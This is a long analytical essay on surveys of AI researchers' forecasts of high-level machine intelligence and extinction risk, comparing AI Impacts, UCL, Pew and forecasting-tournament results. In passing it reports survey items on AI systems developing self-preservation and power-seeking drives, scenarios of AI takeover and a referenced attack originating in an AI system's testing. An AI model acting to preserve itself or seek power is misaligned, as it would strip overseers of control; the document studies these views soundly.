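*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of people who had recently published in leading AI venues, invited regardless of their views on risk. In 2022 the team contacted people who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 took part (17% of those contacted). In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and 2,778 people took part (15%). The 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences held much the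 same opinions as the rest, so the added venues are unlikely to have distorted the comparison between years.

AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026, so the answers predate the attack on Hugging Face, GPT-6 Astra and most of the progress that alarmed Amodei. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, which publish less in these venues than they used to. The surveys therefore show what the wider field thinks, while the people who issued the warnings of autumn 2026 mostly come from a different group.

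### When will machines outdo people?

The surveys ask when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three estimates, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's estimates and then average the curves. The published date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the fitting and the averaging both involve judgement calls, so a difference of a year or two means little.

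| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by | Respondents who want AI safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 49% |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 68% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 70% |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 72% |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in the six years to 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. By the end of 2024, it had moved another five years earlier.

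The dates are much less reliable than the trend. Full automation of labour means machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet respondents in 2024 put full automation 56 years after HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. One possible reason is that they ask about specific occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, just before asking about full automation, which may bring practical obstacles to mind.

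Answers also depend on the wording or format of the question, which is called a framing effect. In the 2023 survey, respondents who were asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away. Others were asked for the chance of HLMI within set numbers of years, and their answers implied 34 years. Even that was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years, so respondents in 2023 clearly expected HLMI sooner than those in 2022.

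An HLMI date of 2042 conflicts less than it seems to with Christiano's fear of a takeover within three years. HLMI includes physical work such as surgery and wiring houses, whereas Christiano's argument only needs AI that can do AI research. Researchers' average forecast in 2023 also gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

They were less sure about an intelligence explosion. The surveys described an argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent in 2022 and 2023 thought the argument had about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median respondent gave a 20% chance of a dramatic acceleration within two years of HLMI, and a 10% chance of AI becoming vastly better than people at every profession in that time. By comparison, Christiano was about two-thirds confident in a sustained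 acceleration by November 2026.

### Three ways to ask about extinction

In 2023 each respondent received one of three questions about the worst outcomes. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers therefore also cover a takeover that left everyone alive but permanently powerless, which Christiano would also count as a catastrophe.

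| What respondents were estimating in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The question about control drew the highest median, even though it describes a narrower event than the first question. If people lose control of AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused their extinction. AI could also cause extinction in other ways, for example if someone deliberately used it to design a virus. So:

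P(AI causes extinction) = P(AI causes it through loss of control) + P(AI causes it in some other way)

If one person answered 5% to the broad question and 10% to the narrow one, the remaining term would have to be −5%, but a probability cannot be negative.

Each respondent saw only one of the three questions, so no individual made this mistake. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views. The broad question should therefore have drawn the higher answers. Naming a specific way for a disaster to happen can make the disaster easier to imagine, and so make it seem more likely. Psychologists have seen this in other settings and call it the conjunction fallacy.

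The survey is only weak evidence that it happened here. People tend to give round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half say 10% or more. For the broad question, 47% said 10% or more, compared with 51% for the narrow one. With groups of these sizes, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

The same jump makes the change in the latest survey look larger than it was. The median answer to the broad question doubled, from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but across all three questions together, the share giving at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%. Researchers had become slightly more worried, which was enough to bring the share giving at least 10% above half and so move the median to 10%.

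### Why one survey produces several numbers

A journalist can correctly report 5%, 10% or 16% from the 2023 survey. The first two are the median answers to different questions, and 16% is the mean answer to the broad question. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people who answered, so a few very high answers can raise it.

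If five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%, their median would be 5% and their mean about 17%. If the most worried one answered 100% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to about 25% and the median would stay the same. The real answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). For the broad question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2% in 2023, and they were 10% and 18.3% in 2024. The press sometimes confuses the median and the mean. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 2023 median as the mean, which understated the mean by more than two-thirds.

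The median describes a typical researcher better than the mean does, but it doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. It would still be 5% if everyone above 5% had said 6% or 100%. Neither number shows that researchers agree on a probability.

Everyone in the 2023 survey also answered a question about the long-run effects of HLMI. They had to assume that it would exist and divide 100% among five outcomes. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the results from 2,704 people:

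| Long-run effect of HLMI on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

Each person's answers had to add up to 100%, so the means do too. The medians add up to only 75%, so they are not a combined forecast for the field.

The mean for an extremely bad outcome was 9%, well below the 16.2% for the direct question about extinction. This is odd, because assuming that HLMI will exist should raise the danger, unless respondents thought weaker AI was the greater threat. The format may explain the difference. Dividing 100% among five outcomes prompts people to assign some probability to the good ones, whereas the direct question mentions only extinction. Grace and colleagues call the answers to the two kinds of question close,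 which is fair for the medians, but the means differ enough that a policy based on one of them would depend partly on the question's format.

### Most respondents are optimists

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The 38% figure comes from the question with five outcomes, and the higher figures come from the three direct questions.

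Many people belonged to both groups. Someone could give 55% to the two good outcomes, 20% to the neutral one, 15% to a moderately bad one and 10% to an extremely bad one. They would be optimistic overall while still seeing a real chance of something like extinction. Nearly half of the optimists (48%) gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. Reporting only the optimism or only the danger misrepresents most of these people. Expecting AI to do more good than harm is a poor reason to ignore its worst failures, since a regulator may be able to prevent some of them without giving up the benefits.

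The surveys also support the earlier point that researchers can expect AI sooner without fearing it more. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%. The median probability of that outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023.

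Respondents had mixed views on whether people could control advanced AI. The 2023 survey listed 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. The median respondent gave every trait at least an even chance except taking actions to gain power, which is central to most arguments that AI could take over. But 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn an AI system's true reasons for a decision, which would make it hard to check whether a system was seeking power. The survey also found that 55% thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

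### Why Dietterich refused to take part

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to answer the survey in 2023 after reading its questions. He told Scientific American ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted a careful analysis of particular risks and of policies to reduce them.

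His complaint about the assumption applies to the question with five outcomes. Someone who gives 10% to an extremely bad outcome there, and thinks HLMI has only a 50% chance of ever existing, puts the overall risk from HLMI at 5%. Reporting 10% as the overall risk would double their estimate. But the three direct questions did not ask anyone to assume HLMI, so the assumption doesn't explain their higher averages.

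Dietterich has better support for his doubt that respondents analyse the risk carefully. The survey didn't ask them to justify their answers. Only 10.3% said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, and 7.6% about its timing. Grace and colleagues cite these low figures as evidence that people with an ideological interest in the subject did not dominate the survey. That is reasonable, but the figures also mean that roughly nine in ten respondents estimated the chance of a catastrophe without having thought extensively about the subject. Those who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. What they learned may have raised their estimates, or they may have studied the subject because they were already worried.

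Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, answered the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked about extinction without saying how extinction would happen. A specific scenario would help respondents picture the event, but it could also raise their estimates, as the question about control may have done.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers believe in the risk, and that at least one survey should find out. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group asks about several topics in more than one way to see whether small differences in wording change the answers, and that it reports when they do. The group also reuses the same questions to measure changes in opinion accurately.

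This is a good defence of the trends, because a question that exaggerates fear by the same amount every year can still be used to measure whether fear is rising. It is a weaker defence of the levels, as Grace and colleagues largely concede. They write that if small changes in wording greatly alter the answers, even the average answer to any one question is a poor guide to the truth. They mention a forecasting study in which the public's estimates of AI's existential risk were nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are used to working with numbers and may be harder to sway. Still, a median of 5% could partly reflect that 5% is a convenient way to say "unlikely".

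### The people who didn't answer

Most researchers ignored the invitations. A reader of Grace's (2024) summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that those who weren't worried about AI might never have opened the survey. This would be non-response bias, which distorts results when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. Dietterich, for example, refused to take part because of his views about the questions.

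AI Impacts paid people to take part and revealed little about the survey's content beforehand, so that a fear of extinction would be less of a reason to join. It also looked up demographic details and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. In 2023, 95% of participants finished, so few gave up after seeing the questions. These checks are reassuring, but people worried about extinction may still have been more likely to respond, since people of the same age, country and seniority can hold opposite views about it.

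The share of AI researchers who see a risk of 10% or more depends heavily on how the people who didn't answer would have responded. In 2023, 15% of those contacted took part, and 47% of the respondents who received the broad question gave at least 10%. If no nonrespondents would have given that much, the share among everyone contacted would be about 7%. If all of them would have, it would be about 92%. Both extremes are implausible. If nonrespondents were half as likely as respondents to give 10% or more, the share would be about 27%. That would still be a substantial minority, but well below half.

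The bias could also go the other way, because researchers who expect little from AI may be less interested in a survey about its future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior researchers, who get less email. Even if it did, seniority made little difference to the probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome. She also noted that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might give different answers.

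Some critics distrust the survey because of its funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy promotes effective altruism, a movement that focuses heavily on the risk of human extinction. A survey by a different team is a better check than guessing at motives. In 2019 another group surveyed authors from the two conferences AI Impacts had used, and 524 of the 2,652 it contacted took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability for an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 2%, compared with 5% in their own surveys. The results are similar enough to suggest that AI Impacts did not invent the concern, though a policy worthwhile at 5% may not be at 2%.

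### How much the choice of people matters

Surveys of people who are already worried can produce far higher numbers. In February 2026, organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on catastrophic risks, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Nine of them gave 70% or more.

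These leaders know the arguments better than most AI researchers, but many of them chose their careers because they found those arguments convincing. Researchers who studied the same arguments and rejected them would rarely attend the summit, so its median can't show what people in general conclude after studying the subject. The question also covered every cause of extinction, including nuclear war, so only part of the 25% is about AI. Some attendees disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not think would necessarily be bad.

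People without expertise in AI can also give high probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' broad question before a discussion of AI risk. The mean was 50.5%, about three times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, and it answered more than two years after the researchers did, when AI had improved considerably.

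Experts' answers can depend as much on how a disaster is defined as on who is asked. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 AI experts were questioned in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if the world carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. Amodei's botnet would count even if it killed no one. These answers can't confirm a high risk of extinction, but they are relevant to governments, which regulate many dangers far smaller than extinction.

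Researchers who give high probabilities don't necessarily want AI to slow down. AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. In 2023, 39% chose a faster pace and 35% a slower one. By December 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% chose faster, 34% chose slower and 29% preferred the current speed. Support for a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%.

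The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October 2026, after the summer's incidents. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. It also reports that 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. The poll was small, and a person can call something plausible while giving it a probability of 2%, so the results can't show how far opinion has moved since 2024.

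## What do AI researchers say when not asked for a probability?

Researchers who distrust probabilities can still say what worries them about AI. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers to name one worry in their own words, and only about 3% named existential risk. A researcher could name a different worry and still agree with AI Impacts' median probability of 5% or 10% for something like human extinction, though the two results seem to clash. The same researcher could also share two majority views from other surveys of AI experts: the expectation that AI will do good and the fear that governments will regulate it too little.

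### The University College London survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found its respondents through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The team listed 165,226 people who had written papers in four AI categories since 2020 and emailed a random 99,516 of them. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. The sample includes social scientists who study AI and scientists who use it as a tool, so it is broader than AI Impacts' samples.

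Most of these researchers were optimistic, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks and 9% saying that the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes researchers who think the risks are as large as the benefits, so some of them may still be worried.

The team then asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. No worry dominated:

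| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Katja Grace criticised the UCL survey's method after the team released early results in 2025. In AI Impacts' FAQ, she puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for her own 2023 survey. She also objects that the team did not explain how it chose whom to survey, reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias, and apparently discarded 20% of the completed surveys.

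The 2026 paper answers some of this. It describes in detail how the UCL team chose authors to survey, and explains that the team kept only completed surveys from people who had ticked a consent form. It gives a response rate of 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts' 15% also includes people who didn't finish, so 7.6% is the fairer figure to compare with it, though it is only half as high. Grace's criticism about non-response bias still stands. The UCL team sent two reminders but paid nobody, and it acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

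Even so, non-response is unlikely to explain why existential risk ranked low. For it to rank as high as malicious use, non-respondents would have to name it about three times as often as respondents did. How the team sorted the answers affects the ranking more.

### What counts as a worry about control

Respondents answered in their own words rather than choosing from options such as "existential risk". The team first tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One team member read a tenth of them and drew up 65 categories, which the team later reduced to 51. An answer could go into as many as three categories, so the shares in the full table add up to about 137%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer as the main coder of the answers and acknowledges that subjective judgement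 shaped the categories.

Those judgements matter a great deal here because the team spread answers about loss of control over several categories. "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" went under existential risk. A fear of making high-stakes decisions with AI that might not share our interests went under alignment and control. An answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grow more capable went under disempowerment. Someone who feared Amodei's botnet would probably have been placed under alignment and control, or under security, and so would not have counted towards the 3%, because existential risk describes how bad a result is rather than the loss of control that brings it about.

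Existential risk, alignment and control, and disempowerment together account for between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers, depending on how many answers fell into more than one of these categories. Adding the "advanced AI" and "safety" categories raises the upper limit to 12%, but some of the answers in those two were too vague to count as worries about control. For example, one person wrote only that AGI was the most interesting development.

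O'Donovan and colleagues combined four categories when they reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The four shares add up to 26.8%, so few answers can have fallen into more than one of these categories. If the three control categories overlapped as little, about 8% of researchers named something close to loss of control. Comparing that 8% with the 25% for misuse is fairer than using the 3% for a single control category, though misuse was still mentioned far more often. Karanam warns that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

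Other categories combine opposing views. The 4.0% who named regulation include people who feared too little of it, too much of it, or bad rules, so the figure doesn't show what they wanted. The team classified one answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands" as incorrect use, though the respondent may well have meant criminals. Karanam found that few people who mentioned misuse explained who would misuse AI or how.

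Respondents' concerns also depended on what they expected AI to become. The survey did not define AGI, but 51% of respondents thought it was inevitable and 24% disagreed. About 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a concern, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype worried 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Yet those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

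### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates which beliefs underlie these differences. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements, most based on objections AI experts had raised in earlier interviews.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
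| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

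The top figure, which Field's abstract gives as 78%, is the most useful to people who want to claim a consensus. But 77% and 43% add up to 120%, so about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, since someone may think the newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want specialists to study it. We can therefore infer very little about how large people think the danger is from their agreement that researchers should be concerned.

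Respondents' answers to different questions tended to go together. People who expected AIs to remain tools were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system. People who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think researchers should be concerned. Field calls these clusters of beliefs "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent", and many respondents held a mixture of the two. The clusters show that much of the disagreement is about whether control would fail, not only about when powerful AI will arrive.

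Most respondents knew little of the theory behind the warnings. Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as keeping itself running, because they help it achieve that goal. Only 21% knew the idea fairly well or well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The abstract overstates this by saying that only 21% had heard of it.) Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Familiarity with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, showed a similar pattern. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

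Field infers that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. The data fit that explanation but don't establish it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. As in AI Impacts' surveys, respondents who were already worried may also have been more likely to read the research. About ten respondents were professional safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship programme that also funded the study, and their work involves both knowing the term and being concerned about the risks. In a sample of 111, they could account for a good part of the correlation.

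Field's own experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Each participant read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. None of the passages changed opinions much. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the result suggests that hearing the argument isn't enough to persuade sceptics. AI Impacts found that researchers who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as everyone else. The most concerned people in Field's survey had a knowledge gap too, as they knew slightly less about practical machine learning.

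The low share who thought existing methods could produce AGI fits a larger survey by the AAAI, the society whose Fellows Etzioni polled in 2016. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of its 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% said they would prioritize designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

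These answers are evidence against the shortest timelines. But like LeCun's similar argument, they leave open whether current AI could help find a better approach, and whether people could control the resulting AI.

### Optimists who want rules

As in AI Impacts' surveys, people who are optimistic about AI are often concerned about it too. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 scientists in the United States in spring 2022 and published their analysis in 2025. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, 40.9% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, 20.6% saw mainly benefits and 9.5% saw mainly risks. Most of the others gave middling answers. Only 21.2% of the public saw both high risks and high benefits.

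That makes ambivalence the most common attitude among AI scientists, but the survey did not directly measure their views on loss of control. The risks in Bao's questionnaire included inequality, threats to personal liberty and job losses. A scientist could rate all of these as very likely and still think a machine takeover absurd. The survey also predates ChatGPT. Its most useful finding for a government may be that respondents on average disagreed that existing regulation of AI applications was sufficient. Even those who saw high benefits and low risks leaned that way.

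Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found a similar combination. Between August and October 2024, Pew surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States. Of these experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% were also more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as were about six in ten members of the public. At least 12% of the experts must have held both views, and probably far more did.

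Many of the experts wanted stricter rules, but 53% of all those surveyed had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. 55% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Distrust of companies was more common among experts at universities (60%) than among those in the private sector (39%).

Pew's results show that supporters of regulation would not be at odds with most of the experts who answered, but not that these experts want a regulator able to stop the development of a model. The question compared two fears and did not define "regulation", so someone who wanted only labels on AI-generated images could have given the same answer as someone who wanted to ban superintelligence. The experts' reported worries were also mostly familiar ones, such as inaccurate information, which greatly concerned 70% of them, and biased decisions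 (55%). Pew did not weight the answers because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the results describe only the people who replied.

### One researcher, three headlines

Suppose Clara works on machine translation at a university. She is almost certain that criminals will use AI to defraud people, because they already do. She thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power. She also thinks the government is doing too little about either danger. Three survey teams contact her:

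| Survey | What it measures | Clara's answer | Headline her answer supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Probability | 5% | Researchers see a 1-in-20 chance of extinction |
| UCL | Top worry | Criminal misuse | Researchers aren't worried about extinction |
| Pew | Policy preference | Government won't go far enough | Experts want stricter rules |

Clara's answers are consistent. She had to decide whether "most worries you" in the UCL question meant the most likely harm, the nearest or the worst, and she named one she sees every week. If she had taken it to mean the worst, she would have named extinction and still put its probability at 5%.

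The gap can be even wider for a whole profession. If 100 researchers all agreed with Clara, their median probability would be 5%, but none of them would name existential risk as their top worry. If instead three of the 100 put extinction at 90% and the other 97 put it at zero, the median would be 0%, but 3% would name existential risk. The second group would mention existential risk more often, even though almost everyone in it dismisses the risk.

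The share of researchers who name a danger first therefore doesn't measure how many take it seriously. AI Impacts' figures are better evidence of that, despite their other faults. They suggest that many researchers are like Clara, since nearly half of those who answered the broad question in 2023 gave at least 10%. Grace writes that AI researchers commonly express more concern about issues other than extinction. The UCL result is therefore roughly what we would expect if her surveys are right, though it would also fit a lower level of concern. The two teams surveyed different people, and neither had a high response rate, so their numbers can't be combined into a precise estimate.

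Policy preferences don't follow from probabilities either. Clara's colleague Dev might put extinction at zero and still want strict rules to protect jobs.

### Should governments turn to present harms?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their results that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". They think that researchers see AI much like any other "normal technology", and that a few powerful people's talk of extinction drowns out other voices and alienates the public.

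There is a good case for this. Fraud and misinformation are happening now, so governments can study them and find out whether a rule works. When researchers and the British public chose harms from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. A government that acted on these would have expert and popular support, which it might not have for measures against a takeover.

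But the ranking doesn't show that future risks should wait, because it counts how many people put a harm first without measuring how likely the harm is, how bad it would be or how much a law could reduce it. Most airline passengers would probably name delays before crashes as their main worry about flying, but aviation authorities should still inspect engines. Those inspections are one reason passengers can worry about delays instead. Engineers know far more about engine failure than anyone knows about loss of control, so the comparison doesn't show that AI needs similar inspections.

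The conclusion also conflicts with the team's own criticism of AI Impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's surveys treat researchers as experts with special knowledge of the future. Karanam likewise values the UCL answers for what they reveal about researchers' perceptions, not as predictions. If researchers can't foresee the future, their failure to mention extinction is no evidence that it is unlikely. Grace defends asking for guesses by arguing that any policy on AI is a bet on what will happen, whether or not anyone states the odds. Her argument also applies to a decision to leave future risks for later.

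Focusing regulation on how people use AI would also leave a gap. Karanam notes that the researchers' focus on use matches recent calls by techno-optimists to regulate AI's use rather than its development. A law about what customers may do with AI would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own testing.

The survey does support the narrower conclusion that a law aimed only at extinction would not address what most researchers say troubles them most. It also offers some support for binding duties. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. However, most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source. The survey did not define "open source", but if it means that anyone can download a model,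 a regulator could not recall one that turned out to be dangerous.

### Surveys since 2024

The UCL paper came out in March 2026, but its survey answers were 20 months old and, like Pew's, dated from 2024. Both surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face. An incident like that could easily move loss of control up a list of top worries. It might change people's probabilities less, particularly if they already expected such incidents.

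*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at universities and frontier companies, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. This is very different from the UCL result, but the interviews were about automating AI research, whereas the UCL question mentioned no particular danger. The interviewers also chose prominent people, several from companies that are trying to automate research. The interviewees agreed that recursive self-improvement was possible but disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, so a survey dominated by universities, as UCL's was, probably understates how seriously researchers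 at frontier companies take the possibility.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a late-2025 study of 272 experts, asked them to rate each risk's probability, its severity and their overall concern separately. Because the same people gave all three ratings, the study avoided part of the problem with Clara's three headlines. The experts assigned the most responsibility for dealing with the risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and judged users and the general public to be the most vulnerable. That supports giving both companies and regulators duties, though it doesn't settle what those duties should be. These experts, too, answered before the attack on Hugging Face, unlike those in the small Cybernews poll.

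## What do forecasting panels add, and how accurate have they been?

Forecasting panels try to discourage careless guesses, which carry no penalty for researchers in a survey because nobody will check their answers. The organisers ask panel members for written reasons as well as numbers, and let them read each other's arguments and revise their estimates over several rounds. They also include questions that will be settled within a few years, so that they can later see who was right.

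Not every panel has all of these features. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the late-2025 study of 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which people rate risks anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and then revise their answers. The method limits the pressure to conform but doesn't by itself reward accuracy.

Panels that do reward accuracy need a formula. A common one is the Brier score:

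Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.64. Exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. If she believes an event is 70% likely and says so, she can expect to score 0.21 on average. If she says 100% to sound decisive, she can expect 0.30.

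### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists selected for their accurate record on short-term questions. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

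No one could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction after it happened, so for distant events the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The method assumes that careful thought brings people closer to the truth, so forecasters can best predict other careful people's answers by trying to find the right answer themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, accept that this worked for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. But they doubt that it works for extinction, where there may be so little evidence that forecasters can best predict other people's answers by repeating whatever number is already in circulation.

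The two Princeton computer scientists think the tournament was the best exercise of its kind, and use its results to show how far apart the answers were:

| Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The median AI expert gave a probability eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. The experts disagreed even more among themselves, with an upper-quartile estimate 48 times the lower-quartile one, so a government that trusted the experts would still have to choose which of them to rely on.

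The experts' 3% is lower than the 5% or 10% in the AI Impacts surveys, but the questions in those surveys also covered permanent disempowerment, so the figures don't conflict.

Hardly anyone changed their mind after months of argument, even among the most active participants, and even though they could earn money by persuading others. They may have had too little time to understand each other, or they may have been arguing about things that no available evidence could settle.

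### Eight weeks of argument

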